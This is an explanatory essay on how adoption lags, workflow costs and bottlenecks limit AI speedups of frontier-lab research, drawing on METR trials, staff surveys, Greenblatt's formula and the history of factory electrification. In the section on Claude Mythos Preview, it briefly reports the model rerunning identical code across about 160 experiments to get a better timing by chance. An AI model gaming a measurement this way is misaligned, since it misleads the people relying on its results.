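# Adoption lags and workflow integration costs in realizing AI research speedups

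## From a benchmark score to faster research

An adoption lag is the time between an AI model becoming able to do a kind of work and an organisation benefiting from it. These lags matter for AI research because the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, now use those models to help build the next ones. Their main tool is the coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. If agents make research faster, better models arrive sooner and may speed up research again. Many forecasts of AI progress depend on how strong this feedback loop is. But an agent speeds up work very little until people learn which tasks to give it, check its output, give it access to their systems and reorganise their work around it. Integration costs are the time and money spent on doing this.

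Those costs explain some of the gap between a model's test scores and the pace of research, but probably not all of it. Following one piece of work from start to finish helps show what else contributes.

A researcher may want to know whether a new way of filtering training data produces a better model. A coding agent may be able to write the filter, launch a test run and read the results. Its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, may suggest that it can, although benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than a lab's own tasks. The researcher then has to hand the job over, and may not, out of habit or distrust or because the agent has no permission to launch runs. The job also has to go faster even after counting the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. The researcher then has to use the saved hours for something worthwhile, rather than for more filters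 that nobody needs. That extra work has to lead to better algorithms, but every idea, including the filter, has to wait for computer time because nobody knows whether it works until a test run ends. Finally, better algorithms have to produce better models, but they account for only part of the improvement in models, and the rest comes from using more computing power for training.

A more able AI leads to better models through a series of steps: researchers use it, their tasks go faster, they produce more valuable work, and that work improves the algorithms used to build models. Some of the gain can be lost at each step. For the later steps, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6x speed-up of engineering becomes only 1.15x or 1.2x for AI progress as a whole, because engineering is only some of the labour that matters, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better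 algorithms are only one source of progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but adds that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". The November instalment, *The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and counts lines of code, experiments and an index of model capability as outputs. These outputs are far apart on the chain, with code somewhere in the middle and only the capability index at the end.

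### Overstated ability, lag or bottleneck

There are three reasons a model can score well on a benchmark without speeding up research. The benchmark may overstate what the model can do. The model may have the ability, but the lab may not have learned to use it yet, which is an adoption lag. Or the lab may use the model well but still have to wait for something else, such as chips to run experiments on. This is a bottleneck, a limit that remains however well people use AI.

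Bottlenecks can cancel much of a speed-up. Suppose a question takes five days to answer, two of them spent coding and three waiting for a run to finish. An agent that makes the coding four times as fast cuts the total to three and a half days, a speed-up of about 1.4x. Even instant coding would only cut it to three days, or about 1.7x, unless the researcher had equally useful work to do during the wait.

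Researchers can distinguish an adoption lag from a shortage of chips or an inflated benchmark score by keeping the model, staff and computing budget fixed and waiting. A lag shrinks over the following months as people write better instructions, build better tools and reassign work. Practice doesn't fix a chip shortage or give the model an ability it never had. Those two problems differ in where work piles up. Finished code sitting in a queue for chips indicates a bottleneck, while people repeatedly redoing the agent's work indicates that the benchmark overstated its ability.

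Labs can rarely run this test cleanly, because a new model tends to arrive before they have finished learning to use the old one. Something close to it appears in the April 2026 system card (the document a company publishes on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked 18 staff whether the model could stand in for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One said it already could. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of further work on its scaffolding, so they thought that part of the shortfall might be a lag. Scaffolding, roughly what others call the harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Anthropic suspected that both counts would have been lower if it had discussed the question with the respondents.

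Anthropic leaned towards the explanation that the model lacked the necessary ability. On Anthropic's automated research tests, the model had passed the mark for 40 hours of human work in two cases out of three, and it made a language-model training program run about 52 times faster on average. Yet staff listed verification, taste and the handling of vague week-long tasks among its weaknesses. In one session, the model reran identical code through most of some 160 experiments to get a better timing by chance. Anthropic did not expect more persistent feedback or better prompting to fix such faults in general. Eighteen people and a handful of anecdotes are weak evidence, but if Anthropic was right, more time with the same model would not have helped much.

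A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. The usual measure is the task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success the horizons people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Results inside OpenAI are also very uneven. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents there completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Naam concludes that the benchmarks are misleading, which seems the most likely explanation for most of the 33-fold gap. Some of the gap could still be adoption lag, because an agent's success on internal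 work depends on the tools and instructions people have given it so far.

### Four meanings of "more productive"

Further along the chain, definitions become a problem. Someone who reports being "4x more productive" with AI could mean any of several things, with very different consequences.

Speed uplift is how much faster a given set of tasks goes with AI than without it. If a chart takes an hour to draw by hand and an agent draws it in ten minutes, the speed uplift on that chart is 6x. Value uplift is how much more valuable a person's total work becomes with AI. If someone produces as much value in four weeks with AI as they would in six weeks without it, their value uplift is 1.5x, regardless of the speed uplift on any single task.

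The speedup on a set of tasks can differ from the gain in value because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. In a May 2026 note on task substitution, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, imagines an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. With AI, the original day's tasks would take six hours instead of eight, a speed uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new day's tasks would have taken twelve hours instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures. If value is proportional to the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, the gain is about 41%.

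The figures differ more when the speed-up is larger. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. This ordering depends on people choosing their tasks sensibly and knowing how much AI helps them, which is a fairly demanding assumption. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

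Surveys show the same spread. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median speed uplift was 3x, while the median value uplift was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how the question was worded. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data, which saves a huge amount of time on something the project hardly needed. Even the value figures may be too high, because people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. Estimates based on transcripts of real work have a similar problem. METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven of its own technical staff on tasks done with a coding agent, and treated those numbers as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

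The other two measures apply to a whole company. Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. At 2x, AI is as useful to the lab as having every employee fit two days of thinking, typing and meetings into one. Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the lab would have to increase its staff to get the same benefit without AI, so 2x means doubling the staff with people of the same skill and knowledge. Extra people need coordinating and can't always split a job between them, so the parallel figure should be higher than the serial one for the same amount of help from AI. Respondents may not distinguish the two ideas, though. METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, would be needed to replace them. It expected higher answers than to its question about time, but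 did not clearly get them.

### Greenblatt's conversion

Suppose the serial labour acceleration at a lab were known. How much faster would its models improve? Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offered a rough formula in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

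Labour here means serial labour acceleration, compute means the growth in computing power for experiments, and the result is a multiple of the old rate of progress. The exponents add up to one, so tripling both inputs would triple the rate of progress. Raising only one has a smaller effect. For example, doubling labour with compute unchanged multiplies the rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

For a serial labour acceleration of 4x and no extra compute, the formula gives an algorithmic speed-up of 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster labour does not speed up. The overall rate is therefore two thirds of 2.15 plus one third, or about 1.75x. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3x.

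The exponents are a judgement, and Greenblatt regards 0.3 and 0.7 for labour as somewhat plausible too. The same sum then comes out like this:

| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress at 4x labour | Overall progress at 4x labour | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

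The last column shows that the labour acceleration needed for a doubling varies almost sixfold within a range that Greenblatt does not rule out. It also depends on what is being doubled. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied the formula to research and development alone, without the third that comes from bigger training runs, so a doubling requires only 3.52x (Kwa 2026).

Greenblatt states some limits of the formula. It is meant for increases of less than about 30x. It describes progress at a given moment and leaves out the tendency of each new discovery to take more work than the last. If labour and compute substitute for each other less easily than the formula assumes, a lab that speeds up its staff without buying more chips will be limited by compute sooner.

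### The 4x figure for Claude Mythos Preview

Greenblatt wrote the formula down in response to one sentence in the Mythos system card. Anthropic had asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI, and reported a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". The company took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. But it argued that productivity on individual tasks does not carry over one-for-one into research progress, partly because promising ideas need testing at scale, and it put the effect on overall progress below 2x. It also reported that the major research contributions first credited to the model turned out, on follow-up, to be real but smaller than they had looked, and that in some apparent discoveries the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

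Greenblatt said that if the 4x meant serial labour acceleration, the median date for an AI that automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3. But he thought this reading very unlikely, and guessed that the true serial figure was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Under the formula, a serial acceleration of 1.55x speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.18, compared with 1.75 for a serial acceleration of 4x.

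The two numbers need not contradict each other. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI. That would measure speed uplift on new tasks, which gives the highest figure of the measures, and someone could truthfully report 4x on it while the company gained far less. The system card did not give the wording of the question, and by METR's account the survey was a poll of 130 people on Slack. METR had reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey on an earlier model and found that it gave little evidence, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, agreed with Greenblatt and added that the respondents were skewed towards the heaviest users.

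Anthropic's own arithmetic is a further hint that its 4x measured something other than serial labour acceleration. Anthropic's estimate and Greenblatt's formula both put 4x below what is needed to double overall progress, but the formula requires 5.3x, while Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or around 40x. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, a requirement of 40x implies a labour exponent of about 0.25, lower than any Greenblatt was considering. Anthropic may have believed that extra labour does very little for research, but it seems more likely that its survey measured something much weaker than serial labour acceleration.

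These views all date from April 2026 and are now out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted as a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. They point out that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7x more productive. By Greenblatt's formula, accelerating overall progress by 1.7x requires a labour acceleration of about 3.7x, while a labour acceleration of 1.7x would accelerate overall progress by only about 1.2x.

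Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling and works back to the labour acceleration it implies. If overall progress has doubled because of software, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about how much of the change is due to AI. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the labour acceleration must be the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Cotra then adds an effect that Greenblatt set aside. After months of faster progress the easy discoveries have been made, so keeping up the pace takes more labour than reaching it did, maybe 10x. Anthropic staff were by then informally reporting about 12x. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, though it is as unclear what people were measuring when they reported 12x as it was for the 4x in April.

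## The productivity J-curve in earlier technologies

Adoption lags are much older than AI. Electric motors probably began driving factory machinery in the United States in 1883, but manufacturing output per hour did not start growing faster until after the First World War. Computers seemed to be following the same course in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow wrote that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had had a similar delay. Factories took a generation to benefit because owners first had to redesign them.

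### How factories used electricity

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines in 1900, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how a steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

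At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a large saving on coal had little effect on total costs.

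The bigger gains came from putting a motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without disturbing the rest, and run cranes through the space where the shafts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These estimates came from enthusiasts, but they suggest why opinions changed. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they used several times as much power as shafts and belts, although salesmen had promised savings on coal.

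Owners had reasons to wait, since the old shafts still worked and putting a motor on every machine required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the machines in groups. According to Devine, the electric share of factory drive rose from under 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Output per hour grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by about half during the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which saved both labour and fixed capital. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish how much of the surge came from rearranging factories and how much from other changes in the 1920s.

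### Investment that the statistics miss

Electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy and lead to further inventions. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models why such technologies can seem to lower productivity before they raise it.

A firm that adopts computers buys equipment, which its accounts record as investment. Its staff also spend time on training, new procedures and adapting software. This is intangible investment, and most of it never appears as an asset in the accounts. While staff do this work, the firm pays the same wages but sells less, so its measured productivity falls. This figure understates the firm's actual productivity because it doesn't count the intangible investment as output.

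Later, the new skills and procedures help the firm produce more with the same workers and machines. Statisticians record this as a rise in productivity, but part of the added output comes from assets they don't count as inputs, so measured productivity growth overstates true growth. The productivity J-curve is named for the dip followed by this rise.

The main equation gives the size of the error:

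true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital combined. Σ adds up the result for each type of capital, such as software and hardware. For each type, z is the price of a unit and λ is what the unit is worth once the firm has it working, including the intangible assets that come with it. If λ/z is 10, every dollar of recorded investment comes with nine dollars of unrecorded intangible investment. The second term, zI/Y, is recorded investment as a share of output. The last term is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of capital.

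Suppose λ/z is 10, firms spend 2% of output on software, software investment grows by 10% a year and capital grows by 5%. The error is 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points of growth a year. If investment growth later slows to 5%, the economy reaches a steady state and the error disappears, because the missing output and the missing inputs cancel. Firms still make just as much unrecorded investment per recorded dollar. If investment grows more slowly than capital, the error changes sign.

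Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that each dollar of research and development was associated with two to three dollars of stock-market value, so the hidden assets were large. Correcting for those assets hardly changed measured productivity, because firms had invested in research and development at a steady pace for decades. The correction for software was much larger because software investment was still growing fast.

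After adjusting for intangibles, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. These estimates are fairly fragile. In their first draft, the gaps were 15.9% and 22%. They lacked company-level data on software and hardware at the time, so they assumed a λ/z of 10, guided by an earlier estimate of about 12 with a standard error of 4. Hidden investment does not explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the draft, the adjustment increased the slowdown from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points a year.

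### Lost output and uncounted output

People often use "J-curve" for two different dips in productivity. In one, staff produce less of their usual output because they are building something useful that the accounts leave out. In the other, output is lost because people are undoing mistakes, running the old and new systems side by side, or waiting for colleagues who are still working out the new arrangement.

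For a research lab, both dips mean less research during the change, but only the first leaves the lab with something useful afterward. Researchers can't cleanly separate the two using stock prices, because λ includes both disruption costs and the value of hidden assets.

American manufacturing provides evidence of real losses. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on a 2021 survey and analysed about 28,500 plants. They also compared about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017 and followed their growth to 2021. The AI was mostly older predictive technology, such as machine vision, and the data predate the spread of chatbots.

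Among the plants, those one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33% less productive, after adjusting for size, management, equipment and other technology. Comparing each firm with itself over time gave a loss of around 2%. A third method gave a loss of 44%, but only for plants that adopted AI because they happened to have AI expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were much less likely than average to be highly digitalised, which probably made adoption harder. The 44% figure also depends on the assumption that AI expertise affects productivity only through AI use, so it is weak evidence about a typical firm and even weaker evidence about a frontier lab.

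The same third method linked AI use to more unfinished goods on the factory floor, more robots and fewer workers. McElheran and colleagues took these changes as signs of costly disruption, in addition to any mismeasurement. The losses were mainly in plants more than 25 years old. Those plants also dropped useful management habits, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers, which could account for roughly half of their loss.

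Among surviving firms, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in revenue per worker. The gain in revenue per worker is much smaller than the earlier 2% productivity loss, so the average adopter may not have recovered that loss by 2021, although the two productivity measures differ slightly. The data don't show when each firm adopted AI, so we can't tell from them when losses turned to gains.

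A late 2025 survey of 734 finance executives provides newer evidence on the rebound. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI implied a productivity gain of 0.6% in 2025 and an expected 1.8% in 2026. When asked directly about output per worker, they reported larger gains. In all four sectors, the gains they reported for 2025 were close to the implied gains for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues interpret this as a delay before better work turns into revenue.

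The executives may also have overestimated AI's effect, as people in METR's earlier study did when judging their own task times. The 2026 figures were the executives' forecasts, so the match between the two years is weak evidence of a lag. The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?* reports that in a separate survey of about 6,000 executives, more than 80% saw no effect on employment or productivity.

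Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* that Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs compared industries and found that personal computers slightly reduced productivity growth for four years and had no clear effect for the next four. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve. Because Peng used measured productivity, the early drag probably reflects both lost output and output that wasn't counted.

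Goldman estimated that each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of intangible investment, and that spending on reorganisation did not rise sharply until the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning their work, rather than the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. The $1.70 is far below the nine dollars that a λ/z of 10 implies. The two figures are not directly comparable because Goldman's includes software, but using $1.70 in the equation instead of nine dollars would shrink the correction to about a fifth of its size.

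### A research team of 100 people

Such an investment can quickly make up for the time it takes. Suppose a team of 100 people does 100 person-months of research each month. If everyone spends 15% of their time for three months building new workflows around coding agents, the team does 85 person-months of research a month and gives up 45 person-months in total.

After that, the team produces 30% more than before, or the equivalent of 130 person-months each month. The extra 30 a month makes up for the lost 45 after a month and a half, four and a half months after work on the new workflows began.

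Someone counting only research would see productivity drop by 15% and then jump well above its old level. The drop would consist entirely of uncounted output, because the missing 15 person-months each month went into the workflows. If the change also disrupted the remaining research and made it 10% less productive, the team would do 76.5 person-months of research a month and give up 70.5 in total. The extra 25.5 would be lost output that created no asset, and break-even would come about 2.4 months after the retooling ended.

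The size of the later gain matters even more. The table goes back to the version without disruption.

| Gain after the change | Months after retooling to break even | Net gain one year after the start, in person-months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 225 |
| 15% | 3 | 90 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 45 |
| 5% | 9 | 0 |

With a 5% gain, the team takes a year to get back to where it would have been, even if the workflows keep their value when a new model arrives. The gain may also build up slowly. If it rose steadily from zero to 30% over three months, the team would break even at the end of that period instead of halfway through.

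### Which delays apply to AI research

The team in the example recovers in months, whereas factories took decades to benefit from electricity, partly because of their physical equipment. Factory owners had buildings, shafts and engines that lasted for years, so it often made sense to wait until they built a new plant before electrifying. A research team can change its code, instructions and review rules without replacing a building. Even ordinary firms mostly rent their AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that subscriptions, services and training made up more than half of AI spending at large firms and nearly two thirds at small ones. A frontier lab does need data centres, but a shortage of chips is a bottleneck rather than a lag.

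Prices were another cause of the delay. Lichtenberg reports that semiconductors and telecom equipment stayed expensive throughout the 1980s, which held back computing. A frontier lab builds its own models and can use them before its customers do, though running agents takes chips it could use for other work. Many computer applications, above all the internet, also became valuable only once enough people had joined, whereas a coding agent can be useful to the first researcher who tries it.

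The historical figures also describe whole industries or economies, so they include the time technologies took to spread between firms. A company that makes a technology can be far ahead of its customers in using it. Devine believes that the first large factory to drive its machines in groups was General Electric's own plant in Schenectady, which had 43 motors by early 1892. Seven years later, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power used to drive factory machinery in the United States.

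The delay has no standard length. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* gives nearly 50 years for steam and about 25 for the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. David defends the comparison between electricity and computers against sceptics in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, but he also stressed in *Computer and Dynamo* that such transitions depend on circumstances and on earlier choices. Lichtenberg nevertheless applies the PC timetable to AI, starting with ChatGPT in 2022, and gets a payoff in around 2030 at the earliest and a peak in around 2034. That may be right for the economy as a whole, but it already looks far too slow for a frontier lab if METR was even roughly right that Anthropic's progress had doubled by October 2026.

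Work still has to be reorganised. Goldman considered this the biggest cause of the computer lag, and cheaper or better models don't remove the need. A lab that uses agents to write code but keeps the same meetings, approvals and experiment plans is much like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts. People also have to discover which changes are worth making, as factory owners did when they bought motors to save coal and found that the layout mattered more.

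Frontier labs should find this easier than most organisations because they are young, their work is already digital, and their staff understand the technology. The worst losses in McElheran and colleagues' data were at old plants with established routines. But General Electric also understood its technology, and it didn't adopt the best design straight away. In 1892, nine years after electric motors first drove factory machines, its Schenectady plant still had about a mile of shafting.

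## Learning to work with AI agents

Before a lab can reorganise its research around coding agents, its researchers have to become good at using them. To save time overall, they have to pick jobs that suit the agent, describe them well, notice when an attempt is failing, and perhaps keep several attempts going at once.

### What users have to learn

Choosing which tasks to give an agent matters because failed attempts waste the user's time. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 25 minutes. If the agent fails, the user has lost 25 minutes and still has to do the job. Using the agent saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 25/60, or about 42%, of the time. For a ten-minute job that needs eight minutes of instructing and checking, the agent has to succeed more than 80% of the time.

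Engineers and researchers at Anthropic seem to follow a similar logic. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of them in August 2025 and interviewed 53. They gave Claude work when they could check it quickly, when it was separate from the rest of a project, or when code quality hardly mattered. They kept design decisions for themselves, and one rarely used Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes.

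The user then has to specify the job. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* recommends a clear goal, constraints and a working definition of "done". For the data filter described earlier, the goal might be to remove duplicated text, the constraint might be a limit on computer time, and "done" might mean that test runs have finished on both the filtered and the unfiltered data.

The agent also needs background that the team may never have written down. An Anthropic employee called this the "cold start problem" and sometimes found it quicker to do the work than to explain it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes an observational study of 19 developers using Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The main barrier was the agent's lack of project knowledge, and supplying that knowledge made it more successful. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that some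 of these developers gave the agent the whole task, while others worked with it to split the task into smaller ones.

Users also have to know when to step in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code, most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Taking over completely is harder for someone who hasn't followed the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot that couldn't edit their code. The agent made the initial task easier, but its users understood their code less well and were poorly prepared to extend it alone.

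Running several agents adds the problem of dividing attention. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, quote a senior Microsoft developer whose coding jobs often needed five to ten clarifying prompts, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. The developer used the waits for reviews and meetings. If a round takes twelve minutes and needs two minutes of attention, one person could in theory keep six agents busy, but only by switching constantly between six problems. There is little evidence on how long people take to learn this. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) points out that almost all productivity studies look at one developer with one assistant.

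### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known experiment on experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the experiment, which METR ran with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over 1.1 million lines of code.

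The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. Because the developers listed their tasks first, permission to use AI could not affect which tasks they chose. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

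Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They were free to ignore AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so the slowdown probably came partly from misjudging when to use it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If a rejected suggestion means doing the work by hand, asking for one saves time on average only when instructing the AI and checking its output take less than 44% of the time the work would take by hand.

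Becker and colleagues found little evidence that practice with AI tools reduced the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks for each developer made little difference, and results did not clearly improve over the first 50 hours of Cursor use.

The one developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, but had been slower with AI. With both included, the estimated speedup for the over-50-hours group is roughly zero.

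### A learning cost or a limit of the models

Anthropic argued in a study of its staff that METR's trial had left out skill in delegation. The conditions that made AI unhelpful in the trial, such as large codebases full of unwritten knowledge, were much like those in which Anthropic's staff chose not to use Claude. The 50% productivity gain the staff reported might therefore come from choosing suitable tasks to delegate.

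This is only partly convincing. METR's developers could also decline to use AI, and in the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, they used none on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. But they had to choose tasks from their own projects, whereas someone at a lab can save suitable jobs for an agent or take on work in unfamiliar code. Anthropic's 50% is also self-reported, and METR's trial had just shown how unreliable self-reports can be.

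The evidence that the models themselves were limited is somewhat stronger. Developers were slowed more on tasks they knew well, where they needed little help, and they complained that the AI edited the wrong places and missed reasons for keeping odd-looking code. Better instructions could have prevented some of these mistakes. But the slowdown didn't shrink over 50 hours of practice with roughly the same models, whereas an ordinary adoption lag should shrink with practice.

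Fifty hours may be too short a test. The programmer Simon Willison reposted a reply in which one of the trial's authors accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, and said the trial didn't really address this. The author also said that testing very experienced users could mislead, because they may have become worse at programming without AI and would then show a larger speed-up even if they were no better at using it.

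A smaller comparison partly supports both explanations. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of trials with developers at a company, where inexperience with agents was a major problem. By the second day, the agent-assisted code had come closer to the code written without AI in quality and readability, but the gap in functionality mostly remained. Some of the improvement came from reconfiguring the agent rather than from the developers' practice.

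### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, it reported data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so the data are consistent with no effect in either group.

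METR considers these figures unreliable because the design depends on people agreeing to do about half their tasks without AI. More developers than before refused to take part under that condition, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

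The missing people and tasks are probably those with the most to gain from AI, so the estimates are likely too low. Some participants also failed to finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Time records had also become less reliable, since people often worked on something else while an agent was running.

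Returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, but they had both more practice and better tools by then, so the change can't show whether skill made the difference. They also did better than the new recruits, even though the recruits' projects included smaller and newer ones, where AI should help more. That is consistent with a benefit from experience, but only ten developers returned, and they may differ from those who were unwilling to come back.

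*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent re-analysis, estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for other tasks. This suggests that developers may have had some idea of which tasks suited AI, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%.

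TFD then roughly corrected for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains were near the top of those observed. This gave a speed-up of about 20%. Half is a generous guess, because developers who withheld some tasks may have submitted most of the others. But if many of the missing tasks were like the one that would take twenty hours by hand, even 20% could be far too low.

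### How results change with experience

People with more practice generally report or achieve better results, but from most of the data we can't tell whether practice was the reason. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey had used agents for only seven months on average, compared with twelve years of programming. Those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in the value of their work. But people who benefit from a tool tend to keep using it, so the gains probably explain some of the additional experience.

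The Anthropic staff survey shows that even early adopters could lose time. Reported time per task fell on average, but some people spent significantly more time on work they did with Claude. They had to debug and clean up its code, and to understand code they hadn't written. A few chose to spend the time on extra testing or on problems they would once have abandoned.

Anthropic (2026) compared new and long-standing users in a sample of one million conversations from February. In its chat product, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference fell to 3 points when comparing conversations that involved the same narrow kind of task, and was 4 points after adding controls for model, country and type of use. Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. The comparison also leaves out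 people who signed up early, got poor results and quit, so 3 to 5 points may overstate the benefit of practice. Most of the conversations were not with coding agents.

Compared with newer users, experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns rather than about 5%. They seem to have learned to watch for trouble instead of checking every step, but the figures don't show whether they finished more work.

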